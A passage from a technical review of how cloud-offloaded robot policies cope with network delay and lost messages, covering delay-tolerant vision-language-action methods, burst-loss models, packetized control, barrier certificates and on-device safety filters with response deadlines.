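VLASH had an unfair advantage in this test, which gave it the arm's true future position instead of a prediction. RTC had the highest score without delay but lost nearly three-quarters of it at a delay of 20 steps, so a test without delay can be a poor guide to how a policy performs with delay.

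The ranking of the methods changed between benchmarks. RTC trained with simulated delay was much more robust on a set of fast-moving two-dimensional physics tasks than on LIBERO. Training VLASH for long delays lowered its performance at short delays by nearly 10 percentage points. A designer who uses VLASH therefore has to decide in advance which delays matter most, which is difficult when the network's delay varies between 0.1 and 1 second.

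### Slow features and a fast head

The server still plans the movements in all of these methods. In another approach, the server works out what the robot should do, and a small network on the device chooses each movement from a current image. *AsyncVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2026) and *TIC-VLA* (2026) do this for robots that navigate.

CloudEdgeVLA, from the team behind the OpenVLA-OFT measurements, takes this approach with robot arms. Its server runs a 7-billion-parameter model on the latest image to arrive and returns a set of features. The device runs a small image encoder on its current camera image. An action head, also on the device, combines the encoder's output with the newest server features it has and outputs the next eight actions. It never waits for the server, and it receives no information about how old the features are.

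The training teaches the system to work with features of any age up to 20 steps:

1. Take the current image from a recording and another from 1 to 20 steps earlier, chosen at random.
2. Run the server's model on both images to get fresh and stale features.
3. Combine each set of features with the device's encoding of the current image, which gives two predicted actions.
4. Compare both predictions with the operator's current action.

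The quantity that training tries to minimise is

loss = (1 − λ) × error with fresh features + λ × error with stale features

where λ starts at zero and gradually rises. The exact position of the gripper in an old image is a poor guide to the current action, while the goal and the rough stage of the task change slowly. The loss therefore rewards the server's model for passing on the goal and the stage, and the action head for taking positions from the current image.

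On LIBERO, the team drew each delay at random from 1 step up to a maximum, with every value equally likely. The ranges cover four types of task:

| Maximum delay | OpenVLA-OFT | VLASH | CloudEdgeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 94–100% | 92–98% |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 4–26% | 46–63% | 83–94% |
| 20 steps (1 s) | 0–4% | 5–28% | 78–92% |
| 40 steps (2 s) | 0% | 0–6.4% | 64–78% |

With a delay of 40 steps, CloudEdgeVLA averaged 73.5%, even though its training included no delay above 20. It was slightly less accurate than OpenVLA-OFT when both had a current image, but more accurate once the image was one step old.

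The team also removed parts of the system and measured success on one type of task with delays of up to 10 steps. The full system succeeded in 94.2% of attempts, compared with 80.6% without the current image on the device and 84.6% with the current image but no training on stale features. OpenVLA-OFT, which had neither, succeeded in 3.6%. Either change alone recovered most of the lost performance. A much larger image encoder added only 0.6 points, which is encouraging for robots with little computing power.

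VLASH's low scores depend partly on the set-up. *FlashVLA* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports 93.1% for VLASH with a constant delay of 4 steps. Agouzoul found about 55% at 20 steps, but used a different base model and supplied true future positions, so the figures are not directly comparable. The LIBERO results are good evidence that CloudEdgeVLA tolerates delay, but weaker evidence that it would beat a carefully tuned VLASH by 72 points.

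The team then tried both systems on a real arm, which had to put a toy bear in a box. In half of the trials, someone moved the target by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was reaching. Each figure comes from 10 trials:

| Added delay | VLASH, static / moved | CloudEdgeVLA, static / moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| 400 ms | 60% / 30% | 90% / 90% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% / 0% | 80% / 70% |

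The method used for *vla.cpp*'s intervals gives a true success rate between 49% and 94% for 8 successes out of 10, between 40% and 89% for 7 out of 10, and between 0% and 28% for VLASH's 0 out of 10. The advantage at 1,000 milliseconds is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The "device" was a workstation with a desktop graphics card, which a small robot could not carry.

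### How old is too old?

CloudEdgeVLA's simulated delays were easier in one respect than those on a real network. They were drawn uniformly at random, so features 40 steps old could be followed by features 2 steps old. If the draws were independent, the chance of ten delays in a row above 30 steps was about one in a million. When a real link stalls, the newest features on the device get one step older at every step until the link recovers. A two-second stall followed by another would leave the arm working from features older than any in the test.

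The developers acknowledge that their training "encourages, but does not mathematically guarantee" tolerance of delay. They also write that a long disconnection can make even the goal out of date, and that a real system still needs time stamps and a local fallback.

In *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026), a large model writes its features to a memory, and a smaller, faster model uses that memory along with its age and a current image. The small model's training also includes old memories. The large model could run at a tenth of its normal rate without a significant loss of performance. In simulations where objects moved, the system performed three to five times as well as a conventional model. One test shifts an object by 5 centimetres when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of it, which is a harder test of reaction than a static scene.

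Nobody has compared the two designs directly, but experience with a real car favours reporting the age of the information. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose AI models steered a Toyota Corolla slowly through a course of cones while the car kept moving between commands. The early software tried to absorb the delay, but in one test the car travelled 2.4 metres while the model planned, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the planned path. The final version reports the age of each image and brakes if a command runs out. Only one of the four models finished the course, on its second attempt, and acting on old images was among the common causes of failure. Knowing the age would also let a robot reject features older than a set limit, which CloudEdgeVLA's action head cannot do.

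### Successful runs can still cause harm

In the toy bear trials, an attempt counted as a success if the arm released the bear inside the box, so an attempt in which the arm hit someone's hand on the way would still have counted. The trials did not count collisions or measure contact force, so they cannot show whether CloudEdgeVLA's remaining failures were harmless.

In navigation research, many of the runs counted as successful can be unsafe. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined six published systems in a simulator that lets robots slide along obstacles. In between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful runs, the robot touched something. When the simulator blocked any movement that would cause a collision, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points.

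Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, added delay. Eight general-purpose models guided a simulated robot along 36 city routes among pedestrians and vehicles. In one version the simulation paused whenever a model was computing, and in the other it kept running:

| | Simulation pauses | Simulation keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
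| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Collisions during the robot's own actions | 3.3 | 6.4 |

The first row does not show the increase in collisions with delay. Most of the extra collisions happened between actions, while the robot waited for an answer, so they include pedestrians walking into it. But collisions during the robot's own actions also nearly doubled. The models received different instructions in the two versions, so delay may not explain the whole difference. The robot also had no fast on-board controller, so this tested the simplest split design.

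Setting the models to reason for longer than they do by default raised total collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per run because the robot spent more time waiting, although collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9. Training a small model on simulated runs for a known, constant delay of 3 seconds reduced its collisions from 17.8 to 2.0 per 100 metres, but that rate would still make a delivery robot unusable on a pavement.

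With RTC, a robot can move smoothly but unsafely. *AsyncShield* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adapted RTC to simulated mobile robots that follow waypoints from a cloud model. With a steady delay of 200 milliseconds, RTC kept closest to the cloud model's intended path, but it reached the goal in only 40% of runs because it steered smoothly into moving obstacles. On a worse network, where one message in ten took between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and others never arrived, it reached the goal in 30% of runs.

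The team's system, AsyncShield, first corrects the waypoints for how far the robot has moved and turned since the camera took the image. A small on-board neural network then steers around obstacles using current laser measurements. On the bad network, AsyncShield reached the goal in 76.7% of runs and spent 1.3% of the time dangerously close to an obstacle, compared with 4.0% for RTC. RTC had no obstacle measurements, so the comparison favours AsyncShield. Without the waypoint correction, AsyncShield's success rate fell to 36.7%, even with the laser measurements. On a real four-legged robot, adding AsyncShield to three cloud models raised successes from 19 to 51 out of 60.

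### Bounds on what a delayed policy can do

AsyncShield's training keeps the expected penalty for coming too close to obstacles below a limit. The limit applies to an average, and *Physical AI* points out that such constraints cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe. A robot that hit someone on one trip in 100 could still meet the limit if it behaved perfectly on the other 99.

A statistical bound would be feasible for some of these systems. The CloudEdgeVLA evaluation included about 6,000 simulated attempts at each delay setting, twice as many as the delivery robot's makers would need to support their one-in-a-thousand claim. If the evaluation had also recorded harmful contacts and found none, that would be much stronger evidence of safety than a success rate, though only for those tasks and that pattern of delays.

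Formal bounds exist for simpler settings. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) computes a shield, or safety filter, that allows for a worst-case delay. It starts from a model of every state the robot and its surroundings can be in, and treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game. The shield permits only actions after which the opponent can never force a collision. With a delay of d steps, the shield must decide on each action d steps in advance, so the action must be safe in every state the world could have reached by then. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes tests of such shields in a driving simulator, where they had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and other cars.

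The guarantee applies to any policy, including a large neural network, because the shield replaces every unsafe action that the policy proposes. But in the worst case, the computation grows as the number of states to the power of d, the delay in steps. With 1,000 states and a delay of 3 steps, that is a billion cases. The method is usually much faster in practice, but it needs a complete model of the surroundings, and nobody has such a model for a busy kitchen, for example. The guarantee also fails if the delay exceeds the assumed maximum.

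A filter that uses current measurements on the device avoids much of this difficulty. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a barrier-function filter to a vision-language-action model and sharply reduces its collisions with stationary obstacles. The model takes 243 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, while the filter checks each action in 49 milliseconds, just within LIBERO's limit of 50 per step. The filter must let the arm touch the object it is supposed to pick up, and it identifies that object from the large model's internal calculations. If the large model ran on a server, this information would arrive late too. If the target changed during the delay, the filter could allow contact with the wrong object even though its measurements of every obstacle were current.

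## Lost messages and broken connections

Every method for coping with delay works only if an answer eventually arrives, but wireless links also lose messages. Engineers call a message that never arrives a *dropout* and several dropouts in a row a *burst*. An answer that arrives too late to use has the same effect as a dropout. For the delivery robot, a one-second stall on Wi-Fi counts as a burst of 20 dropouts, even if the network eventually delivers all 20 messages.

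The number of lost messages a machine can tolerate depends on how it moves without correction. A delivery robot stopped on the pavement stays where it is, but a robot balancing on two wheels tips over, falling faster the further it leans.

### How many messages have to arrive

Suppose a balancing robot carries most of its weight about 75 centimetres above its wheels and sends a server 20 messages a second. Without correction, a small lean grows by a factor of about 1.2 in the 50 milliseconds between messages. If the server estimates the lean from these messages, any error in its estimate grows by the same factor with each missing message.

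Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, calculated how many messages have to arrive to keep such an error in check. They studied the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, and assumed that each message gets through or fails independently of the others. Suppose the error grows by a factor a per step and messages arrive with probability s. For a system with a single changing quantity, the argument runs as follows:

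1. A missing message multiplies the squared error by a², and new disturbances add a little more.
2. An arriving message brings the squared error back below a fixed limit, however large it was before.
3. On average, each step therefore multiplies a large squared error by about (1 − s) × a².
4. The average stays bounded only if this factor is less than 1.

Solving for s gives

s > 1 − 1/a²

The right-hand side is the *critical arrival probability*. For the balancing robot, with a = 1.2, it is about 0.31, so nearly 70% of messages can go missing. The critical probability rises to 0.75 if the error doubles at every step. In the team's simulation of a system with a = 1.25, where the critical value is 0.36, the error grew dramatically when 30% of messages arrived, but not when 40% did.

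Losing commands on the way back has a similar effect. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, found the same limit in systems of this simple kind.

Most real machines have several quantities that change together, such as lean, speed and direction. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, showed that the formula usually still works if a is the growth factor of the fastest-growing part. An exception is a machine in which one quantity doubles at each step, another doubles and changes sign, and the sensor measures only their sum. Measurements taken an even number of steps apart contain the same combination of the two quantities, so the server needs one from an odd step and one from an even step to separate them. Mo and Sinopoli's formula for this case requires 94% of messages to arrive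 instead of 75%. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, proved that measuring at slightly irregular times removes this problem.

### Why a bounded average is not a safety guarantee

An error can have a bounded average and still be dangerously large at times. Suppose 40% of the balancing robot's messages arrive, which is above the critical 31%. About three times a minute, ten or more messages in a row will go missing. Ten missing messages multiply the error by about six, so an error of 2 degrees becomes 12. If the robot falls over when the error exceeds 10 degrees, it may do so within a minute.

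Sinopoli and colleagues state that they studied the average error, not a limit that the error would stay under with high probability. A safety argument needs such a limit, because the robot falls the first time the error is too large.

A safety guarantee also has to cover a stated period of time. If losses are independent, even a very good link will eventually lose any given number of messages in a row. If a robot cannot tolerate five losses in a row, no controller can keep it safe forever. Its designer can only say how likely five losses in a row are within an hour or a year of use.

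### Independent losses and bursts

That likelihood depends heavily on whether losses cluster. Suppose the delivery robot is in danger whenever it loses five messages in a row, a quarter of a second in which it travels half a metre. It sends 72,000 messages an hour, and the link loses 1% of them.

If losses are independent, the chance that five particular messages are all lost is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The robot would lose five in a row about 0.000007 times an hour, or once in 16 years of continuous driving.

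Wireless losses are rarely independent. Guo and colleagues traced Wi-Fi stalls to devices that repeatedly lose their turn on a crowded channel, and the outdoor link that Sun and colleagues measured often dropped to nearly zero. In either case, a message is more likely to be lost if the one before it was lost.

The usual way to describe this is the *Gilbert-Elliott model*, in which the link switches at random between a good and a bad state. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, use a simple version in which every message arrives in the good state and none arrives in the bad state. It has two parameters. The failure rate p is the chance that a loss follows an arrival, and the recovery rate q is the chance that an arrival follows a loss. From these,

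share of messages lost = p/(p + q)

average burst length = 1/q

If bursts average ten messages, q is 0.1. The robot still loses 720 messages an hour, but they now come in 72 bursts. A burst reaches five messages if the link fails to recover four times in a row, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The robot would therefore meet a dangerous run about 47 times an hour. The table shows how this number changes with the average burst length when the link always loses 1% of messages:

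| Pattern of losses | Bursts per hour | Bursts of five or more per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 713 | 0.000007 |
| Bursts average 2 messages | 360 | 23 |
| Bursts average 10 messages | 72 | 47 |
| Bursts average 50 messages | 14 | 13 |

The last row has fewer dangerous bursts than the one above it, but they last 2.5 seconds on average, and at full speed the robot would travel 5 metres in that time. A network operator could truthfully advertise 1% loss in all four cases, so the robot's makers have to record how long the bursts last to tell the cases apart.

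Bursts also change the condition for a bounded average error. For a system with a single changing quantity, it becomes

a² × (1 − q) < 1

The failure rate p does not appear in this condition, so the share of messages lost no longer matters. For the balancing robot, q must be above 0.31, so bursts must average fewer than about 3.3 messages. If they average ten, the average squared error has no upper limit, even if the link loses only one message in 10,000. Such a burst has a 90% chance of continuing at each step, and each further step raises the squared error by 44%. The error grows faster than the probability falls, so the longest bursts contribute the most to the average even though they are the rarest. If the losses were independent, the same robot could lose two-thirds of its messages and its average squared error would still be bounded.

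A common remedy is to send each message twice. If losses were independent, this would cut the loss rate from 1% to 0.01%. If losses come in bursts that average ten messages, a copy sent right after a lost original has a 90% chance of being lost too. Copies help more if they travel over a separate link that fails at different times.

The Gilbert-Elliott model can underestimate how long a burst of lost messages will last, because it assumes the burst is equally likely to end at every message, however long it has already lasted. A robot that drives behind a metal container may have no signal until it comes out on the other side. It then needs a plan for stopping safely as well as a way to fill in for a few missing commands.

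### Holding, zeroing or following a plan

During a short burst of lost messages, the device must still send its motors a command at every step. It can repeat the last command it received, send a zero command, or follow a plan that arrived earlier.

The robot that steers towards a line along the middle of the pavement shows the difference. It starts 40 centimetres to the left of the line, and there is a kerb 15 centimetres to the right of it. The server tells the robot to move right at 0.8 metres per second, and the next 14 messages go missing. The robot has to act on that one message for 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds:

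| During the burst | Position after 0.75 seconds |
|---|---|
| Hold the last command | 20 cm to the right of the line, past the kerb |
| Apply zero sideways speed | 36 cm to the left |
| Play back a plan | 8 cm to the left |

The last command was correct when the server sent it, but the robot should have steered less and less sharply as it neared the line. A plan would have included those gentler commands.

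Applying zero keeps the robot away from the kerb, but its effect depends on what the command controls. A zero speed command stops the robot, while a zero acceleration command leaves it moving at the same speed, possibly into the bin. For the balancing robot, applying zero motor force during the same burst would let a lean grow about 13-fold.

Schenato compared holding and zeroing mathematically, assuming independent losses. He scored each method by a weighted sum of how far the system strays from its target and how much effort the motors use. He found that neither method is always better, even for systems with a single changing quantity. Which is better depends on the loss rate and on how the designer weighs accuracy against effort. The right command usually changes little from one step to the next, which favours holding, but it shrinks towards zero as a stable system settles, which favours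 zeroing. Earlier researchers had often chosen zeroing mainly because it made the equations simpler. The score measures average performance, so a designer who cares about the kerb has to check that separately.

Sending a plan is called *packetized control*. Each message contains the command for the present step and several later ones, which the device stores in a buffer. Each new message replaces the stored plan, and if a message is lost, the device uses the next stored command. The action chunks that vision-language-action models produce work in much the same way, so robots that use them already have some protection against short bursts of lost messages.

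### How long should the plan be?

Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems*, give a rule for choosing the number of commands, m. If the link loses each message independently with probability r, then over T steps

probability of a burst of m or more ≤ (T − m + 2) × r^m

The designer picks the smallest m that makes the plan acceptably unlikely to run out. Suppose the delivery robot's makers accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of this per hour. If each message independently has a 1% chance of being lost, four commands are enough, and they cover only 0.2 seconds.

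If the same losses came in bursts averaging ten messages, the robot would need a buffer of about 108 commands, which cover 5.4 seconds. A pedestrian can walk more than 8 metres in that time, so the later commands would be based on an outdated view of the street. A buffer can bridge gaps of a few steps, but the robot still needs current information about people nearby.

In the design by Akbarzadeh and colleagues, a device that reaches the end of its plan repeats the final command until a new message arrives. If that command was to drive at 2 metres per second, the robot keeps driving. A designer could avoid this by ending every plan with a stop, provided that stopping is safe at that point.

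### Barrier certificates for links that lose messages

The barrier function in the braking example rules out a collision as long as its premises hold. With random losses, a designer often cannot rule out harm completely but can calculate an upper limit on its probability. The tool for this is a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the system's state that is never negative. Unlike the margin h, it is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

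1. B is at most n in every state where the system can start.
2. B is at least b in every unsafe state.
3. From any state, B grows by at most c per step on average, taking losses and random disturbances into account.

It follows that

probability of harm within T steps ≤ (n + cT)/b

To see why, suppose we take a very large number of runs and freeze each one when it becomes unsafe. After T steps, the average of B over all the runs is at most n + cT. B is at least b in every frozen run and at least zero in the others, so the average is also at least b times the fraction of runs that are frozen. That fraction is therefore at most (n + cT)/b.

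For example, suppose n = 1, b = 100, c = 0.01 and T = 100. B starts at 1 or less, and its expected value grows by at most 1 over the 100 steps, so the probability of harm is at most (1 + 1)/100, or 2%.

At 20 messages a second, 100 steps last five seconds. The limit rises to 11% after 1,000 steps and reaches 100% after 9,900 steps, or about eight minutes. From then on, this certificate guarantees nothing, though the system may not have failed. To limit the chance of harm to one in a thousand over an hour, b would have to be about 721,000.

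Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei (2025), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints*, applied this to a simulated electrical circuit whose controller was remote. The link lost 7% of measurements and 10% of commands, and measurements arrived three steps late. When a command went missing, the circuit held the previous one. Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues then extended the method to packetized control and to systems with more complicated equations:

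| System | Losses | Steps | Certified chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuit | 7% of measurements, 10% of commands | 100 | at least 90% |
| Jet engine compressor | 4% of commands | 100 | at least 90% |
| Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test equation | 1.5% of commands | 200 | at least 93% |
| Invented system with two quantities | 3% of commands | 200 | at least 93% |

The team also tested the invented system in a harder case, where 7% of commands were lost and the delay was three steps instead of two. The plan needed four commands instead of three, and the certified chance of staying safe was 92%.

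The certificates are conservative. In 100,000 simulated runs of each of the last three systems, at least 99% stayed safe. But the simulations assumed, as the certificates do, that messages are lost independently, so they don't show how safe the systems would be if losses came in bursts. The safety margin outside the assumptions can be small. In simulations, the circuit stayed safe with delays of up to three steps but entered the unsafe region when the delay was four.

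Neither method could certify a robot that runs a vision-language-action model. Both require known equations for how the system changes over time, which must be linear for the circuit and polynomial for the other systems. The controllers are short formulas, while an action model has billions of parameters and takes images as input. The calculation also grows with the delay and the length of the plan, because B must account for past states and stored commands. In the harder case, a system described by two quantities needed a certificate that depends on twelve.

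Both methods also assume a constant delay and independent losses. To cover bursts of losses, B would also have to depend on whether the link is in its good or bad state, and neither method includes that dependence.

The circuit's controller receives no confirmation that a command arrived, so it calculates as if every command had taken effect. A server that predicts the delivery robot's position from the commands it has sent would have the same problem. If a brake command is lost, the server will predict that the robot is slowing down while it is still moving at full speed. The device can prevent this by reporting which command it last applied, but those reports may also be lost during a burst.

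### Split networks that tolerate missing features

When engineers split a neural network between two layers, each input produces a large set of features that may fill more than a hundred packets. Some of those packets can be lost on the way to the server. The server can ask the device to resend them, which takes time, or continue with the features it has.

Itahara, Nishio and Yamamoto (2021), in *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks*, trained a network to carry on. Their method, SI-NR, works as follows:

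1. During training, software sets a random share of the features at the split point to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.
2. In use, the device shuffles the features before it packs them, so that a lost packet removes scattered features and not a whole block of neighbouring ones.
3. The server fills the gaps with zeros, scales up the rest and completes the calculation.

(Machine-learning researchers call the first step "dropout" too, but it is a training technique and does not involve a network link.)

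On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as "dog" and "ship", SI-NR was about 90% accurate with 20% of packets missing, less than one percentage point below its accuracy with every packet. With more than 60% missing, a network trained with all its features lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy, while one trained with 40% of its features removed lost only a little.

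Resending lost packets would have kept the full accuracy but made the delay unpredictable. In the SI-NR set-up, sending each packet once takes about 58 milliseconds. With 20% loss, resending raises the average to about 73 milliseconds, with no upper limit on the delay. SI-NR therefore fixes the transmission time and lets the quality of the answer vary. This suits a robot with a deadline only if the robot can cope with a wrong answer.

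Later work made the method easier to apply. *Communication-oriented Model Fine-tuning for Packet-loss Resilient Distributed Inference* (2021) adds the simulated losses while fine-tuning an already trained network. Okada and Nishio instead add a small network on the device that adjusts the features before transmission. The original network stays unchanged, so their approach can be used even when its owner does not let others modify it. On CIFAR-10, this kept accuracy above 90% with 75% of the features missing, while the unadjusted network's accuracy collapsed when more than about 50% were missing. Their images of the features suggest that training with losses spreads the useful information over many features, so that no small group is essential.

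These results depend on how realistic the simulated losses are. Okada and Nishio removed each feature independently, in both training and testing, but a real link loses whole packets. *Every Packet Counts* (2026), a study of image compression, criticises an earlier system for removing single channels (layers of features) during training, although a lost packet removes several related channels at once. The paper's own design removes whole packets during training, along with any later features that the receiver cannot reconstruct properly without them.

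Which packet goes missing also matters. *Feature Partitioning and Semantic Equalization for Intrinsic Robustness in Semantic Communication* (2025) compares two common types of network that rebuild images from partly lost features. Convolutional networks, the type that SI-NR uses, relied heavily on a few channels, and image quality fell when those were lost. Transformers, the type behind most large language models, were more robust when each packet held its own set of channels.

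SI-NR's shuffling makes packets more alike, but it does not help when a burst removes all of them. At 58 milliseconds per image, a Wi-Fi stall of 200 milliseconds would lose about three entire images. Itahara and colleagues found that splitting the network at a later layer lost less accuracy when many packets went missing. But a later split also makes it more likely that every packet for an image is lost, because the features fit into fewer packets, about four at the last split instead of 131. With 20% independent losses, all four would go missing for about one image in 600, so a robot that sends 20 images a second would lose an entire image roughly every 30 seconds.

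### Why average accuracy gives no bound for one image

At 90% accuracy, a robot that processes 20 images a second would get two of them wrong every second on average. The errors may cluster, because consecutive images look alike. If the network fails to recognise a child in an unusual costume, it will probably fail again on the next image 50 milliseconds later, so voting over several images gives less protection than it would if the errors were independent.

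Average accuracy can also look stable while individual answers change. If each of 131 packets has an independent 20% chance of being lost, usually between 17 and 35 go missing, so accuracy over thousands of images barely changes from one test to the next. But the answer for a particular image may be right with one set of 26 missing packets and wrong with another. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, too many to test, and none of these studies proves a limit on how far a missing packet can change the answer.

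The server can at least count the packets that arrive. If too few arrive, it can discard the image and send no answer, which the device can treat like any other dropout. This protects against answers based on very little data, but not against losing the few packets that matter most for a particular image.

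## The on-board safety check and the deadline for the server's answer

When the server's answer is missing or unusable, the device has to stay safe without it. A safety filter, a small program that corrects unsafe commands, can do part of this. The filter can run on the device, which has current measurements, or on the server, which has more computing power but older information.

### Checking on the device or on the server

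Beger and colleagues compared the two placements by calculating how large a disturbance each can tolerate. A disturbance is anything that makes the next state differ from the predicted one, such as a push or a slippery patch of pavement.

A filter cannot measure the next state in advance, so it applies the barrier rule, h(next state) ≥ (1 − g) × h(present state), to a prediction. If a command satisfies the rule with room to spare, the prediction can be somewhat wrong without putting the system at risk. The error it can absorb is

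D = [h(predicted next state) − (1 − g) × h(present state)] / sensitivity

where the sensitivity is the most that h can change when the state changes by one unit.

A filter on the device starts from the present state, so its prediction is wrong by at most one step's disturbance. It therefore tolerates any disturbance up to D. A check on the server starts from an old measurement, and its errors build up:

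1. Every step adds a new disturbance of at most w.
2. Every step also multiplies the existing error by up to a growth factor, L.
3. After r steps, the error is at most w × S(r), where S(r) = 1 + L + L² + … + L^(r−1).
4. The rule compares two states, and the server has to predict both. The error in the later state counts in full, and the error in the earlier one counts (1 − g) times.

If the delay is n steps and the server checks m steps ahead, these errors add up to at most w × G, where

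G = S(n + m) + (1 − g) × S(n + m − 1)

The server's check therefore tolerates a disturbance of

D/G − jitter term

Suppose errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, g is 0.5, the delay is four steps and the server checks one step ahead. S(5) is 6.1 and S(4) is 4.6, so G is about 8.4. Without jitter, the server's check tolerates about 12% of the disturbance that a filter on the device would. If the device's filter could absorb a push of 10 centimetres per step, the server's check could absorb 1.2. The share falls quickly as the delay grows:

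| Delay | G | Share of the local filter's tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 2 steps | 4.4 | 23% |
| 4 steps | 8.4 | 12% |
| 8 steps | 19.3 | 5% |
| 20 steps | 92.6 | 1% |

For a robot that sends 20 messages a second, the last row corresponds to a one-second delay.

The jitter term covers the part of the delay that the server cannot predict. It equals the effect of a command on the state, multiplied by the largest unpredicted delay in steps and by the largest change in the command per step. If each step of unpredicted delay can shift the robot by 0.5 centimetres, one step would reduce the tolerance from 1.2 to 0.7 centimetres. Three steps would leave no tolerance, so the server could no longer guarantee anything.

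Looking further ahead also reduces the tolerance. If the server applies the rule ten steps ahead with the same four-step delay, the share falls from 12% to 2.5%.

### Why the server should still plan ahead

Both checks have the same spare margin, D, in the comparison, but a server that plans ahead can often keep a larger one by turning the robot early. A filter that looks only one step ahead reacts late and can leave the robot stuck. If the server keeps ordering the delivery robot to drive straight at the bin, the filter will slow it to a stop and then reject every further command to move forward. The robot is safe, but it will stay in front of the bin until someone changes the plan.

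Beger and colleagues therefore combine the two. The server plans a path that satisfies the barrier rule with an allowance for its prediction errors, and a filter on the device checks each command against current measurements. If the server can't find a plan that satisfies the rule, it may relax the rule at a penalty, because the device's filter determines the final command. The server also has to reserve some of the motors' strength so that the filter can make corrections, but the team has not yet worked out how much to reserve.

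They tested all three designs on a simulated arm with three joints that had to reach two points while avoiding two round obstacles. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the arm stayed out of a 5-millimetre margin around the obstacles:

| Delay, in steps of 50 ms | Filter on the device | Check on the server | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, constant | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| 2, plus up to 1 unpredicted | 100% | 90% | 100% |
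| 6, constant | 96% | 72% | 100% |
| 5, plus up to 1 unpredicted | 100% | 64% | 100% |

The device's filter stayed reliable at every delay, but it corrected the arm at the last moment. In a typical run, the arm came within 0.03 millimetres of the margin, compared with 1 to 5 millimetres when the server did the check. Its motor commands also changed 8 to 17 times as abruptly as with the server's check. With the combined design, the commands changed up to 1.3 times as abruptly at the two shorter delays and more than twice as abruptly at the two longer ones.

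The simulation left out the extra allowances that the theory requires, so the local filter's few failures do not contradict the proof, and the combined design's perfect score does not test its guarantee.

A filter can also make the large model's task harder. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that corrections can lead a vision-language-action model into situations its training demonstrations did not cover, and proposes more varied demonstrations as a remedy. In a split system, the device also has to report each correction, because the server's predictions depend on which commands the robot carried out.

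### How long the device can wait

A filter on the device can also calculate the *response deadline*, which is the longest time the device, in its present state, can wait for the server before safety is no longer assured.

When the delivery robot drives towards the bin at 2 metres per second, the margin h shrinks by 2 metres every second, so the deadline is h/2 seconds. At 3 metres from the bin, h is 2 metres and the robot can wait one second for the server's answer. At 1.5 metres it can wait 0.25 seconds, and at 1 metre it has to brake at once. The robot can gain time by slowing down. If it were moving at 1 metre per second, its deadline at 1.5 metres would be 1.25 seconds.

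This makes better use of the network than a fixed speed limit, because the robot can drive faster when nothing is near and rely less on the server when something is nearby.

The idea comes from research on controllers that save computation by updating only when necessary. *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a controller that uses the current state to calculate when it must next update its command.

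Deadlines of this kind can become impractically short. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Ong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a straightforward rule sets no minimum time between updates, so no real computer could follow it. The paper uses a stricter safety condition to guarantee a minimum. Even with no server involved, a device holds each command until its next update, which can cause safety violations. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) examines the common assumption that frequent updates keep these violations small, and adjusts the commands so that none occur.

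### The EnergyShield deadline

*EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) applied the deadline to offloading. The goal was to save energy in a self-driving car by running its neural networks on a nearby server whenever this was safe.

The car's filter keeps it out of a circle of radius R around an obstacle by correcting the steering. Its barrier function depends on the distance to the obstacle, r, and on the car's direction:

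h = [σ × cos(a/2) + 1 − σ]/R − 1/r

The angle a is 180° when the car points straight at the obstacle and 0° when it points directly away. The designer chooses σ, between 0 and 1, based on how sharply the car can turn. For example, with R = 4 metres and σ = 0.5, the car must stay at least 8 metres from the obstacle when driving straight towards it, but only 4 metres when driving directly away.

While the car waits for the server, it holds its last command. The deadline is the time T that solves

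A × T × e^(B×T) = h

A is an upper limit on how fast h can change at the start of the wait, given the car's state and the command it is holding. B is an upper limit on how quickly that rate can grow as the car moves.

Suppose h is 0.1, A is 0.8 per second and B is 2 per second. If the rate stayed constant, the deadline would be 0.1/0.8, or 0.125 seconds. Allowing for growth reduces it to 0.102 seconds. The car works in steps of 20 milliseconds, so this covers five full steps. It must subtract one because its position estimate is already a step old, which leaves four. The same calculation for other margins gives

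| h | Deadline | Usable steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.024 s | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.056 s | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.102 s | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.176 s | 7 |

The car can store such results in a small table, so looking up a deadline takes almost no energy. Each decision then works as follows:

1. The car calculates its position relative to the obstacle on board.
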